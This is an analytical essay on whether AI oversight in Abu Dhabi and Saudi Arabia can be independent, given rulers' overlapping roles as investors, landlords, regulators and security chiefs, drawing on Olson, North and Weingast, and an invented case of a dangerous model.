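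Some of this overlap exists because Abu Dhabi is small and most people there who understand AI work for the state or its companies. A council without them might be independent but know little about AI. Other countries with few experts add outsiders, such as foreign academics or retired judges, but everyone on the October list is a royal, an official or an executive.

### MGX's stakes in the laboratories

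The fund also invests in frontier AI companies outside the Gulf. It joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026), and later invested in xAI. Mubadala had already acquired a large stake in Anthropic that had belonged to the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX.

MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI fund, now also owns part of Anthropic. Al Bayan reports that MGX's board reviewed the fund's part in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round, which valued the company at $965 billion. All the investors in that round together bought less than 7% of Anthropic, so MGX can't have gained control through it. The board also discussed the fund's investment in SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February 2026. MGX therefore has money in at least three companies that train frontier models.

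These holdings give the fund a financial reason to want its companies to be safe, since a disaster at Anthropic would cost it a fortune. At the October meeting, the directors noted fast revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which were preparing for possible stock market listings, and discussed selling part of some holdings to give early investors cash. A postponed model or a public safety scandal would hurt most just before a listing, so the fund also has a reason to prefer that problems stay quiet for a few months.

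### OpenAI's agreements of 2 November

Altman came to Abu Dhabi at the start of November 2026 and met Crown Prince Khaled. OpenAI then signed a series of agreements, as The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reported. There were four, by the count of Stanciuc (2026), in *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments*:

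- The emirate's government is using OpenAI's models to check applications for permits and certificates against its rules, starting with food imports. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it.
- Mubadala will use AI to look for investments and assess their risks, with help from OpenAI and Inception42, a subsidiary of G42.
- Inception42 will spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools across the UAE.
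- ADNOC will use OpenAI's platform for AI agents, running on G42's computers.

ADNOC expects to produce a complete development plan for an oil or gas field in hours instead of months, according to *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agreement, whose value the companies have not disclosed, also includes cybersecurity work.

None of this is alarming in itself. Checking the paperwork for a shipment of cheese is a very low-risk use of AI, and the government has kept people in charge of the decisions. But a member of the AI council heads the Abu Dhabi organisation behind each of the four agreements, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking Gulf investment at the time. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in early October that the company wanted $30 billion. A day after the signing, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi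 partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) put the possible round at $20 billion to $30 billion and reported that funds from the region were still discussing whether to join.

No public evidence shows that either side made OpenAI's Abu Dhabi partnership conditional on the fundraising, or the reverse. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) cites a senior Abu Dhabi official who said the partnership began early in 2026, months before the fundraising talks reported in October. But Phenomenal World cites reports that Altman had been trying to raise $50 billion or more from Gulf funds since early 2026, so the dates don't establish whether the two were linked.

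Organisations under the Abu Dhabi leadership are now OpenAI's landlord, shareholder, customer and regulator, and perhaps its next big investor. These combined roles give the leadership more leverage over OpenAI than a regulator would have alone, which a supporter could call an advantage. *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026), an editorial in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, argues along similar lines that advanced technology and reliable government can reinforce each other. But if the leadership ordered a halt as regulator, it would lose money in each of its other roles.

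### The minister and the federal Authority

Al Olama, who chairs the federal AI and Data Authority, has much less of a conflict of interest than Sheikh Tahnoon. No public source links him to a stake in an AI laboratory or a seat at MGX. His conflict comes from the job itself, because the Authority must grow the digital economy as well as set AI standards. If a safety rule drove a big data centre to Qatar, he would miss one of his own targets.

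Many democracies have also made the mistake of having one agency both promote and regulate an industry. The United States Atomic Energy Commission did this for nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it regulated the industry too leniently. The UAE has no legislature that could force such a split against the rulers' wishes.

Al Olama also lacks the rank to overrule the people he might need to. He is a minister of state and not a royal, while the country's largest AI company is in the portfolio of the president's brother. The cabinet is also leaning towards promoting AI. In April 2026 it renamed its Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government*.

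### Riyadh: one man at the top of everything

The Saudi arrangement is simpler. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs SDAIA, according to InDiplomacy's *SDAIA spearheads Kingdom’s rise in global AI governance bodies* (2026). He became chairman of the Public Investment Fund in 2015, and when the fund launched Humain in May 2025, the official announcement named him as its chairman too. The evidence for the fund and Humain posts is older than the evidence for Sheikh Tahnoon's seats at the AIATC and MGX, so either could have changed since. He would still be prime minister and heir to the throne without them.

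In Abu Dhabi, the president ranks above the AI chairman and does not chair G42 or MGX, so he could in principle hear a complaint about his brother's company and side with the complainant. In Riyadh, an SDAIA official worried about Humain would have to raise the concern with SDAIA's chairman, who launched Humain. The only person above the chairman is his father, King Salman, who is 90 and has handed him most of the business of government.

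The history of ALLaM shows how little separates the regulator, SDAIA, from the company, Humain. SDAIA developed the model, and Humain took it over, along with other SDAIA projects, when the crown prince launched the company. Humain later merged with the AI arm of Aramco, the national oil company (Alexander describes both steps). If SDAIA now examined ALLaM for dangerous behaviour, it would be assessing its own earlier work on behalf of a chairman who was responsible for the model before and after the transfer.

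Transferring its model left SDAIA with one fewer conflict of interest as a regulator, but it still runs systems large enough that its own inspectors should be concerned. InDiplomacy lists the Shaheen III supercomputer, a data pool that draws on more than 430 government systems, and a government data centre called Hexagon, with a stated capacity of 480 MW. That exceeds the combined capacity of all the kingdom's data centres in early 2026, so most of Hexagon was presumably not yet running.

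The agency also works on international rules. In February 2026 its president, Abdullah Alghamdi, announced that Saudi Arabia had joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a group of more than 40 members hosted by the OECD. SDAIA also presented its regulatory approach at a UN commission in Geneva that April. Membership has some value because foreign colleagues may ask Saudi officials awkward questions, but it does not add independent members to SDAIA's board.

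Saudi Arabia also owns part of xAI, a company it may host. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX bought it, according to press coverage cited by Phenomenal World. If xAI builds its planned 500 MW site in the kingdom, the Saudi state will be its landlord, shareholder and regulator, much as Abu Dhabi is to OpenAI.

### What the security services might want

The financial conflict of interest is less worrying than the security one. An owner who could lose billions over a dangerous model has at least some reason to fix it, while a security service might find the same model useful.

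Both governments have published principles for responsible AI, but Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* finds that the Gulf frameworks exempt security uses. Saudi Arabia's 2023 ethics principles, issued by SDAIA, do generally rule out profiling and mass surveillance, but they are not legally binding and SDAIA cannot enforce them. The city of Riyadh has more than 1,600 AI cameras in its parks and squares to detect "unsafe or irregular behavior", and the authorities decide what counts as irregular. In Dubai, the police programme Oyoon ("eyes") had linked 300,000 cameras by 2023, with facial recognition and number plate readers, according to SMEX.

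The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Gulf states differ from the EU in what happens after a system is exempted. The history of phone-hacking software helps show this difference because governments of several kinds bought the same product, Pegasus. Made by the Israeli company NSO Group, it can read a phone's messages and turn on its microphone.

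SMEX lists the Emirati and Saudi governments among those documented as using Pegasus spyware against journalists, lawyers and activists. Its Emirati examples include Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights campaigner who was repeatedly targeted with it and is now in prison. The Emirati foreign ministry said in 2021 that press allegations of spying on journalists and others were "categorically false", and a Saudi official quoted by the state news agency denied similar claims the same week.

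Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid is prime minister of the UAE, and the AI and Data Authority reports to his cabinet. In 2021 the High Court in London found it more likely than not that his agents, or those of Dubai or the UAE, had used Pegasus spyware on the phones of his former wife and her lawyers, with his express or implied authority. He has always denied it.

The gravest allegation against Saudi Arabia concerns Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist whom Saudi agents killed in Istanbul in 2018. According to Arab Center Washington DC, Pegasus reportedly infected the phones of some of his friends and relatives days before his death. NSO has denied that its software was connected to the killing. In a report released in 2021, American intelligence agencies assessed that the crown prince had approved an operation to capture or kill Khashoggi. The Saudi government rejected the assessment, and the crown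 prince denies giving the order.

The UAE has also developed its own tools. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that ToTok, a popular Emirati messaging app, was spying on its users, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. One of its creators denied the allegation. Arab Center Washington DC points to the app's ties with DarkMatter, an Emirati firm linked to a secret hacking programme called Project Raven. DarkMatter's chief executive said in 2019 that the company had never carried out offensive operations. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military staff agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle US criminal charges over hacking work for an Emirati company that news reports identified as DarkMatter. DarkMatter's founder, Faisal Al Bannai, now sits on Abu Dhabi's AI council.

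Democracies have abused spyware too. Spain dismissed its intelligence chief in 2022 after Pegasus was found on the phones of Catalan separatists and government ministers. In Poland, parliament opened an inquiry after a change of government into the earlier use of Pegasus against the opposition. In both countries, people outside the intelligence services were able to question how the spyware was used. Neither Gulf government has held a public inquiry into any of the cases above.

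These cases are several years old and involve software far less capable than a frontier model, so they can't show what either government would do with one. They are still relevant to whether oversight would be independent. If testers found that a model could break into almost any phone, a regulator should see a reason to stop it. Sheikh Tahnoon would receive that finding as both head of the AI council and national security adviser, and the two roles might call for different decisions.

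### Would a ruler who owns the economy protect it?

Defenders of the monarchies have a serious reply, drawn from the American economist Mancur Olson. His "Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development" (1993) compares rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next one. A bandit who settles down and monopolises the theft does better by taking only a part each year and protecting his victims from other bandits, so that they keep producing. He may even pay for roads. Olson said such a ruler has an "encompassing interest" in the country, because someone who takes a large share of everything it earns also bears a large share of any damage to it.

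Olson was writing about taxes and public goods, but his reasoning extends to disasters. A Gulf ruler controls the oil, the biggest companies and the investment funds, so an AI disaster would reduce his revenue. A private AI company can lose no more than it is worth, and its managers can find other jobs. On this view, the concentration of ownership that worries critics makes the ruler careful.

How far this works depends on where the damage falls. Suppose a precaution costs the ruler an amount $C$ and lowers the probability of a disaster by $p$. The disaster would do damage $H$ at home and $A$ abroad, and the ruler bears a share $s$ of the damage at home. If he considers only his own losses, he takes the precaution when

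$$s \times p \times H > C$$

For the world as a whole, it is worth taking when

$$p \times (H + A) > C$$

In an invented example, a precautionary delay costs the ruler $2 billion and lowers the probability of a $200 billion disaster by 4 percentage points. He bears half of any domestic loss and none of any foreign loss. If all the damage would occur at home, the delay saves him an expected $4 billion (0.5 × 0.04 × $200 billion), so he orders it. If nine tenths would occur abroad, it saves him only $0.4 billion, so he doesn't. In both cases, the delay reduces the world's expected losses by $8 billion.

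Olson's argument is therefore strongest for **accidents at home**. If an AI agent shut down the plants that supply Abu Dhabi with desalinated water, the ruler would lose money and might lose some authority. He would also have to worry about foreigners leaving. Migrant workers make up 88% of the UAE's residents, according to Arab Center Washington DC, and a few scares could damage an economy that depends on people who can go home. A Gulf ruler may well have a stronger personal interest in preventing this kind of accident than an official in Brussels, but he still has to learn of the danger in time.

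These rulers have less reason to prevent harm abroad, where most of the harm from a stolen or misused frontier model could fall. If criminals used one to attack hospitals in Manila, Abu Dhabi would suffer almost no harm unless somebody traced the attack back. But Olson's critics might miss that the rulers also have a stake in other countries' economies. Gulf sovereign wealth funds manage more than $5 trillion, by Alexander's estimate, and much of that is invested abroad. A catastrophe big enough to crash the world's stock markets would hurt these rulers badly, so they do have an interest in preventing disasters overseas, but only those large enough to noticeably reduce the value of their investments.

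The argument fails more completely when misuse would strengthen the ruler. A model that reads everyone's messages and picks out likely dissidents does harm that he does not bear and would probably count as a benefit. Olson's bandit cares about revenue, but a real monarch also has to stay on the throne, and he may accept a somewhat poorer country in return for a safer reign.

Small risks taken for a lead over rivals are harder to judge. A ruler who owns most of an economy gets most of the gain from winning a race and bears most of the domestic loss from an accident, so he might weigh the two sensibly. But he leaves out what his rivals and other countries would lose, and he may reason that if he waits, somebody else will take the same risk anyway. Alexander finds no coordinated Gulf approach to AI and notes that the states may be competing, so Abu Dhabi and Riyadh can each use the other as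 an excuse. Washington and Beijing do this too, but a monarch who likes taking risks can put his whole country in danger without asking anyone.

In "The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule" (1996), Olson and Martin McGuire argued that a democratic majority normally has a more encompassing interest than an autocrat, because its members earn most of the country's income as well as controlling its taxes. Olson also warned that an autocrat who expects to lose power soon goes back to behaving like a roving bandit. That warning would apply strongly to a ruler who feared a coup, but it applies weakly here for now. Mohammed bin Salman is 41 and may rule for decades, and a dynasty that means to pass on its wealth has reason to think further ahead than the next election.

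### An invented case in Abu Dhabi

The following case is invented, and it concerns the incentives attached to the offices, not the character of the people who hold them.

An American developer called Northlight trains its next model on the Abu Dhabi campus. MGX owns a small part of Northlight, which plans to go public in the spring. A month before the model's launch, Northlight's testers find that it can break into the control systems of electricity grids with very little human help. Fixing this would take about four months.

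Northlight's managers hear first. No published Emirati rule obliges them to tell the government, and the terms of such leases are not public, but suppose the chief executive decides to tell G42. G42's chief executive then tells his chairman, who also chairs MGX and the AI council and is the national security adviser. That one conversation informs the landlord, the investor, the regulator and the security establishment. The federal AI and Data Authority may hear nothing, because the compliance work in its published mandate concerns federal bodies.

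Several parties could halt the launch. Northlight could postpone it, and G42 could switch off the power, which would stop further training but not delete copies of the model held elsewhere. The council has a remit to oversee AI projects, and the ruler could order a halt. The US government might also step in. Within the UAE, however, everyone below the ruler with both the information and the authority to act works for the same chairman or sits on his council.

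Northlight would lose four months of sales and perhaps its place in the queue for a stock market listing. Its chief executive might also worry about the next funding round. G42 would probably lose little money, because a tenant normally pays rent whether or not it launches anything, but G42's reputation as a host could suffer if the story came out. The shares MGX owns would fall in value.

The chairman would lose money through MGX, but he also has a strong reason to want the flaw fixed. Iran hit data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and he can't want it to get a tool for attacking power grids. This is what Olson called an encompassing interest, and it might be enough to stop the launch.

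Making the danger known would not be enough. As national security adviser, the chairman may see some value in a model that can get into an enemy's grid. He would serve all his posts best by quietly delaying the public version, keeping access to the dangerous one, and telling nobody until after the share sale. That would be safer than launching on schedule, but foreign grid operators would get no warning, and a government would hold a powerful weapon that no outside body knew about. Intelligence agencies in democracies also hoard hacking tools, but their heads do not usually chair the company that makes the discovery or the council that regulates it.

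### The same case in Riyadh

Northlight trains the same model at a Saudi site that belongs to Humain, which also owns some of Northlight's shares. The testers find the same thing.

Again, no binding AI rule requires Northlight to report it, since SDAIA's Responsible AI Policy is still a draft and its risk framework is only guidance. If Northlight told Humain, Humain's chief executive would take the matter to his chairman. If the chairman is still the crown prince, the news would then have reached the top of the state.

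The news might instead come through SDAIA, for example if an engineer there hears about it from a friend. The agency's president would then have to decide whether to tell the crown prince, who chairs the agency, that a project the prince launched has a serious problem. The president may get some private credit if he is right, but if he is wrong, he will have delayed one of the kingdom's most visible projects over a false alarm and embarrassed his own chairman. A cautious official might wait for more tests, even though the launch is only a month away.

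The crown prince could stop everything within the hour, faster than anyone in Abu Dhabi below the president. He would lose money through the Public Investment Fund and some credibility for his plan to make the kingdom an AI power, but he would protect a grid that supplies his own oil industry. Like Sheikh Tahnoon, he has reasons to fix the model and to avoid announcing the flaw.

The two cases differ most if the first decision is a bad one. In Abu Dhabi, a council member who thought the chairman was wrong could take the objection to the president, who did not personally sign the deal and has other brothers and advisers to consult. That would take courage and might fail. In Riyadh, the objector would have to ask the crown prince to reverse his own decision.

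## Can a ruler who can change any rule make a binding promise?

In the invented Riyadh case, the crown prince could have announced before Northlight arrived that the kingdom would stop any model able to attack power grids, whoever owned it. But when the testers find such a model, he can waive the rule, reinterpret it or replace it by royal order, and nobody in the kingdom can hold him to the old version. A promise is hard to believe when the person making it can change the rules at will, which economists call the commitment problem.

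The ruler may have been sincere when he made the announcement. A few months later, with a share sale coming and billions at stake, his reasons have changed. Outsiders who expected this never gave the announcement much weight.

### How English kings became better borrowers

The best-known study of the problem, North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), is about loans to English kings. In 1617 James I borrowed just under £100,000 in London for one year, at 10% interest. When the year ended he paid the interest, refused to repay the loan and made the lenders renew it. They did not get their money back until 1628, when his son was king. North and Weingast show that lenders had no legal recourse. Judges served at the king's pleasure, and the early Stuart kings openly dismissed two chief justices, Coke and Crew, for ruling against the Crown. The kings also controlled a higher court,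 the Star Chamber, where they could win cases.

A king who expects to borrow again has a good reason to repay. North and Weingast argue that this reason fails when he may soon lose his throne, usually in a war, because he then cares little about loans ten years from now. Rulers also turned on their lenders when richer lenders appeared. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun operating on a larger scale.

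A ruler can try to make his promises credible by keeping his word for a long time, or he can accept limits that he cannot remove. North and Weingast say that history offers very few examples of rulers who became credible through good behaviour alone. England placed limits on the Crown after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. Judges kept their posts unless a court convicted them of a crime or both houses of Parliament removed them. Parliament also controlled new taxes, and it had helped depose two kings in forty years, so William had reason to take it seriously.

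Lenders offered the Crown far more money once it had less power to cheat them. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

Other historians doubt that the new limits worked so quickly. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that British borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688, and that wars explained much of the movement. If they are right, lenders took a long time to trust the new institutions, and a Gulf state that set up a truly independent AI regulator might also wait years for others to trust it.

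The English story also depended on the king being short of money. Kings were supposed to "live on their own", paying for government out of Crown lands and customs duties, and the Stuarts could not. Gulf rulers can fund their governments from oil, so no assembly in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh has been able to trade taxes for limits on the ruler.

### From loans to regulators

*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) applies the same reasoning in a comparison of telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. A phone company spends heavily on cables that are useless anywhere else. Once they are in the ground, a government can please voters by forcing prices down to a level that covers the running costs but not the cost of the cables. The company will keep operating, since some income is better than none, but it won't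 invest again.

Companies that expect a government to break its promises stay away. Spiller and Tommasi (2004), in *The Institutions of Regulation*, describe a water company that did invest, Azurix, which paid almost $440 million for a concession in the Argentine province of Buenos Aires in 1999. It soon accused the provincial government of breaking written commitments, including one on price increases, and gave up the concession after two years.

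Levy and Spiller found that many kinds of regulation can work if something restrains officials from acting arbitrarily. In *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector*, Spiller and Vogelsang (1994) attribute this restraint in Britain to the courts' tradition of upholding contracts. Jamaica used a detailed licence. In *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*, Spiller explains that a government can't in principle rewrite such a licence on its own, even where the executive is very strong. But he warns that Jamaica's terms were so generous to the company that a later government might want to renegotiate them.

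This kind of restraint makes regulation rigid. Levy and Spiller concluded that some countries may need inflexible rules before anyone will trust them. That is a problem for supporters of rule by decree, whose main argument is flexibility, because a ruler who can tighten a safety rule in an afternoon can drop it just as quickly.

Promises about safety also differ from promises to investors because the people they protect may not know when they are broken. A phone company notices when a regulator cuts its prices, and its lawyers can challenge the decision. But if a ruler quietly lets his own AI company skip a test, the company has no reason to object, and the people put in danger may never find out. Legal protection for investors therefore doesn't protect the public from what the investors own. It could even make safety shutdowns harder, if a licence written to protect a data centre's owner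 let him claim compensation for them.

### What a reputation is worth

Even without courts, a ruler might keep a safety promise because he wants people to trust him next time. Simple arithmetic shows when that is enough. Suppose he has promised that no model will launch from his country without passing a safety test. Breaking the promise brings him a one-off gain $G$. If outsiders find out, he loses a benefit $B$ every year afterwards, because chip suppliers and customers go elsewhere. He values next year's money at a fraction $d$ of this year's, the money of the year after at $d^2$, and so on. The total loss is then

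$$dB + d^2B + d^3B + \dots = \frac{dB}{1-d}$$

Outsiders find out with probability $p$, so he keeps the promise if

$$p \times \frac{dB}{1-d} \ge G$$

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose $B$ is $2 billion a year, $d$ is 0.9 and $G$ is $10 billion. The full loss is then $18 billion.

| Situation | Expected loss ($ billion) | Gain ($ billion) | Does he keep the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
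| Outsiders are certain to find out | 18 | 10 | Yes |
| They have a 50% chance of finding out | 9 | 10 | No |
| They are certain to find out, but he fears for his throne ($d$ = 0.8) | 8 | 10 | No |
| They are certain to find out, but forgive him after two years | 3.4 | 10 | No |
| They have a 50% chance of finding out, and defying a court costs him another 4 | 11 | 10 | Yes |

With these numbers, the promise fails if the chance of discovery drops below about 56%. That chance depends on reporters, inspectors and employees who talk, so secrecy can lead a ruler to break a promise he would otherwise have kept. $G$ is also likely to rise as models improve. A ruler may happily apply a rule to a mediocre model but find he has much to lose by applying it to the best model in the world.

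The case with $d$ = 0.8 is North and Weingast's point about war. A frightened ruler breaks his word even if everyone will know.

Forgiveness may be the bigger problem in practice, because the basic formula holds only if outsiders stay away for ever. After the killing of Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, several of the world's best-known financiers pulled out of that month's investment conference in Riyadh. Some returned the next year. The cases differ, but it is hard to see why investors would stay away longer over a skipped safety test than over a murder.

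A court helps by adding a cost, $K$, for defying it:

$$p \times \left(\frac{dB}{1-d} + K\right) \ge G$$

Spiller and Tommasi include the cost of disregarding the judiciary among those that deter governments from breaking their promises. In the invented example, a $K$ of $4 billion is enough to make the promise credible at a 50% chance of discovery. A court could also order a halt before a launch, which would be more useful than any penalty afterwards. But if the ruler can dismiss the judges, or if nobody is allowed to bring the case, $K$ is close to zero and the promise is again not credible.

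### Why some autocrats build real courts

A clever autocrat might therefore want judges he can't control. Ginsburg and Moustafa's *Introduction* to a 2008 book on courts under authoritarian rule found that some autocrats do create such courts, often to reassure investors. In Egypt, the classic case, the rulers needed private money after state-led development had faltered, so they set up a Supreme Constitutional Court with real independence, according to Moustafa's *Law versus the State* (2003). The court had unusual control over its own appointments and could strike down laws. Within a decade it was ruling against the government and expanding political rights, according to Moustafa's *Law and Courts in Authoritarian Regimes* (2014).

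However, Ginsburg and Moustafa note that the court never ruled on challenges to the emergency laws or military trials of civilians that kept Egypt's regime in power. In 2001 President Mubarak appointed a new chief justice from outside the court, and the court became much more docile.

Other rulers avoided the risk. Some let ordinary courts work freely but send sensitive cases to special courts. Singapore combines respected commercial courts with firm political control. Moustafa also cites research on Sudan, where international arbitration could reassure investors without giving local judges new power.

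In December 2009, when Dubai's state-owned conglomerate Dubai World could not pay its debts, the ruler issued a decree creating a special tribunal for claims against the company. He appointed three senior judges from the emirate's English-language courts, two British and one Singaporean. Dubai gave the creditors judges they could trust because it badly needed the creditors' cooperation.

A ruler may also want courts for his own information. Ginsburg's *Administrative Law and the Judicial Control of Agents in Authoritarian Regimes* compares lawsuits against officials to fire alarms, since citizens do the watching and pay for it. In China, according to research cited by Moustafa, people who sued local officials in the administrative courts won at least part of their case 40% of the time. A ruler's need for information is perhaps the best reason for optimism about the Gulf. A ruler who fears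 an AI accident at home should want somebody to sue a lax regulator, though he has less reason to want lawsuits against a company he chairs.

Ginsburg and Moustafa expected secure regimes to empower courts more often, because such regimes can wait for the benefits. They also wrote that Saudi Arabia could manage without broad legal protection for investors because it had oil. The Saudi and Emirati governments have since sought foreign companies, and their legal reforms have mostly served business.

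### The Emirati courts

Article 94 of the UAE's constitution makes judges independent. The president appoints the judges of the Federal Supreme Court by decree, with the approval of the seven rulers. Article 97 protects these judges from removal except on listed grounds, but those include the end of a contract as well as misconduct. Many judges in the country are foreigners on fixed terms. Gabriela Knaul, then the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, visited in 2014 and warned that such judges had little job security. A foreign judge who loses his job may also have to leave the country.

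Most disputes about a data centre in Abu Dhabi would go to the emirate's own courts. As of 2025, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, another brother of the president, chaired the department that runs them. He also chaired Mubadala, which founded MGX with G42. He doesn't decide cases, but a judge who ruled against G42 would work for a department whose chairman had a business interest in the company's success.

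A company can ask the Emirati courts to annul a regulator's decision. Challenging a law is harder for a company or citizen, who has to raise the point in an existing lawsuit and hope that the judge refers it to the Supreme Court, while an emirate can take a federal law there directly. Courts also decline to review acts of sovereignty, a loosely defined category that covers the ruler's high political decisions. Even a company that wins a judgment against the state may not be paid, because federal law forbids creditors to seize public property.

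The country's English-language commercial courts, one in Dubai's financial free zone and one in Abu Dhabi's, have a much better reputation. Their judges include senior figures from England and other common-law countries, and they publish their reasoning. They have ruled against powerful companies. In 2014, for example, the Dubai court held that it could enforce an arbitration award against Meydan, which developed the emirate's racecourse and has close ties to the ruler. If Northlight's lease named one of these courts, Northlight could probably sue G42 for cutting off its electricity in breach of contract. But the courts handle civil and commercial disputes, so they could not strike down a ruler's decree or order the AI council to inspect a model. Rulers also created these courts by law. In September 2021 the ruler of Dubai issued a decree, effective within days, abolishing an arbitration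 centre that the Dubai zone had run with the London Court of International Arbitration and that companies all over the world had named in their contracts.

The UAE treats its critics differently from its creditors. In July 2024, a federal court in Abu Dhabi sentenced 43 people to life in prison after a mass trial of dissidents on terrorism charges.

### The Saudi courts

Saudi Arabia's Basic Law also calls the judiciary independent. Under Article 52, the king appoints and removes judges by royal order, on a proposal from the Supreme Judicial Council. He also appoints most of the council's members.

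Outsiders can't easily tell how safe Saudi judges feel. In 2023 the campaign group DAWN reported that prosecutors had charged ten former judges with treason and accused them of being too lenient in security cases. Khashoggi founded DAWN, which is a fierce critic of the crown prince. No public court record confirms or refutes its account. If it is true, Saudi Arabia treated these judges more harshly than the Stuart kings treated Coke and Crew, who were only dismissed.

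Legal protection against the government seems stronger in ordinary disputes. A separate system of administrative courts, the Board of Grievances, can cancel official decisions and award compensation. The phone company Mobily filed hundreds of lawsuits against penalties from the telecoms regulator, and its accounts show that the board cancelled many of the penalties, worth hundreds of millions of riyals. So a company that thought SDAIA had fined it unfairly could challenge the fine before the board.

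However, Mobily was asking the court to restrain a regulator. An AI safety case would more likely involve a worried engineer or citizen who wanted the regulator to be stricter with Humain. No such case is publicly known in either country. No domestic court is known to have upheld a safety order against G42, MGX or Humain, though perhaps only because nobody has issued one.

The Board of Grievances can't hear cases about acts of sovereignty, so it can't review a royal order. In November 2017, King Salman used a royal order to create an anti-corruption committee under the crown prince and exempt it from existing laws and regulations. The committee could arrest people, freeze their assets and ban them from travelling. The authorities held princes, ministers and businessmen in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh, and later said that settlements had brought in more than 400 billion riyals (over $100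 billion). Some of the detainees may well have been corrupt, but no court publicly tested the evidence, and outsiders still don't know what most of them agreed to hand over, or why.

Business law has improved since then. In 2021 the crown prince promised four new codes to make court decisions more predictable. The government issued the code for contracts and other civil matters in June 2023. Two years later, it had still not issued the code of criminal penalties, which would limit how judges can punish dissidents.

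### What "financial and administrative independence" means

An independent regulator could in theory provide some of the restraint that these courts don't. Gulf governments have set up several that are independent on paper. Thatcher (2009), in *Governing markets in Gulf States*, found that an important reason for creating stock market and telecoms regulators was to attract money and expertise from outside the region. The UAE routinely describes such bodies as enjoying "financial and administrative independence".

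A good example is the *Federal Decree by Law of 2025 Regarding the Capital Market Authority*, which governs the body that oversees the UAE's stock markets outside the financial free zones. Its powers are impressive. It can inspect the companies it supervises at any time, along with their parent companies and subsidiaries abroad, and it can punish violations. But the independence clause is followed by a sentence that has the Authority report to the cabinet, and the cabinet's role goes well beyond receiving reports:

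- It appoints the board, which has at least seven members on renewable three-year terms, and picks the chairman.
- It approves the Authority's policies and its organisational structure.
- It can exempt anyone from the conditions for joining the board.

The exemption matters most, because it lets the cabinet waive the conditions for anyone it likes. The conditions themselves are strict and sensible, and they show that Emirati drafters know how to write a rule against conflicts of interest. They exclude serving ministers and any director or senior manager of a company the Authority licenses. A similar rule would bar Sheikh Tahnoon from chairing Abu Dhabi's AI council while chairing G42, and would bar G42's chief executive from being a member.

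The *Federal Decree by Law of 2021 Establishing of the Emirates Data Office* uses the same phrase for the data office, which never began operating, and describes it as "affiliated with the Cabinet". Its head is appointed by federal decree. The office gets an annual appropriation from the state, sends its draft budget to the finance ministry and hires people under the ordinary rules for federal staff. It reports to the cabinet once a year, and everything companies submit to it is confidential. In practice, independence means that the office is a separate legal body that can sign contracts and go to court in its own name.

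A government could still choose not to interfere with a regulator that depends on it. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) points out that a regulator can be independent in practice without formal independence, and that formal independence does not guarantee independence in practice. A respected official whom the ruler listens to may get more done than a board with perfect statutes. But outsiders can often examine only the statutes, and these statutes leave the important choices to the cabinet.

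If the founding law of the new AI and Data Authority contains the same phrase, it will be worth checking who appoints the board, who can remove its members and who can waive the rules. Oversight may improve as the industry grows, since Young's *Markets Serving States* finds that financial institutions in the Gulf have in many ways followed economic growth instead of preceding it. But if AI regulation also follows growth, frontier AI would have no proper regulator during the riskiest early years.

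### Are monarchs more constant than elected governments?

Defenders of the monarchies can argue that a focus on courts overlooks how these rulers keep their word. A monarch may rule for forty years, while an American president has at most eight. The monarch also needs foreign companies to keep coming, so he has to be reliable.

There is good evidence that rulers with this power can keep a commitment for decades. Saudi Arabia has kept its currency at 3.75 to the dollar since 1986, and the UAE has kept the dirham at about 3.67 since 1997, both through several collapses in the oil price. In 1939 the ruler of Abu Dhabi granted a group of Western companies a 75-year oil concession. The state took 60% of it in the 1970s, but the companies kept the rest until the term ended in 2014. Saudi Arabia, however, had taken over all of Aramco by 1980, more than a decade before its concession was due to end,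 though it paid compensation.

Elected governments can be fickle on AI too. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. An AI company could reasonably have trusted a Gulf monarch's promise more than that order, but executive orders are the part of American law that most resembles a decree, because a president can issue or cancel one alone. If Congress had passed the same requirements as a statute, Trump would have needed Congress to repeal them.

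The monarchies' record also includes sudden reversals. In June 2017 both countries cut off trade and travel with Qatar, a neighbour in the same customs union, and maintained the embargo for three and a half years. In August 2018 Saudi Arabia froze new trade and investment with Canada after Canadian officials called for the release of jailed activists. The UAE's free zones had promised companies decades without tax. When the government introduced a federal corporate tax in 2023, it kept a zero rate for these companies, but only on income that met its conditions.

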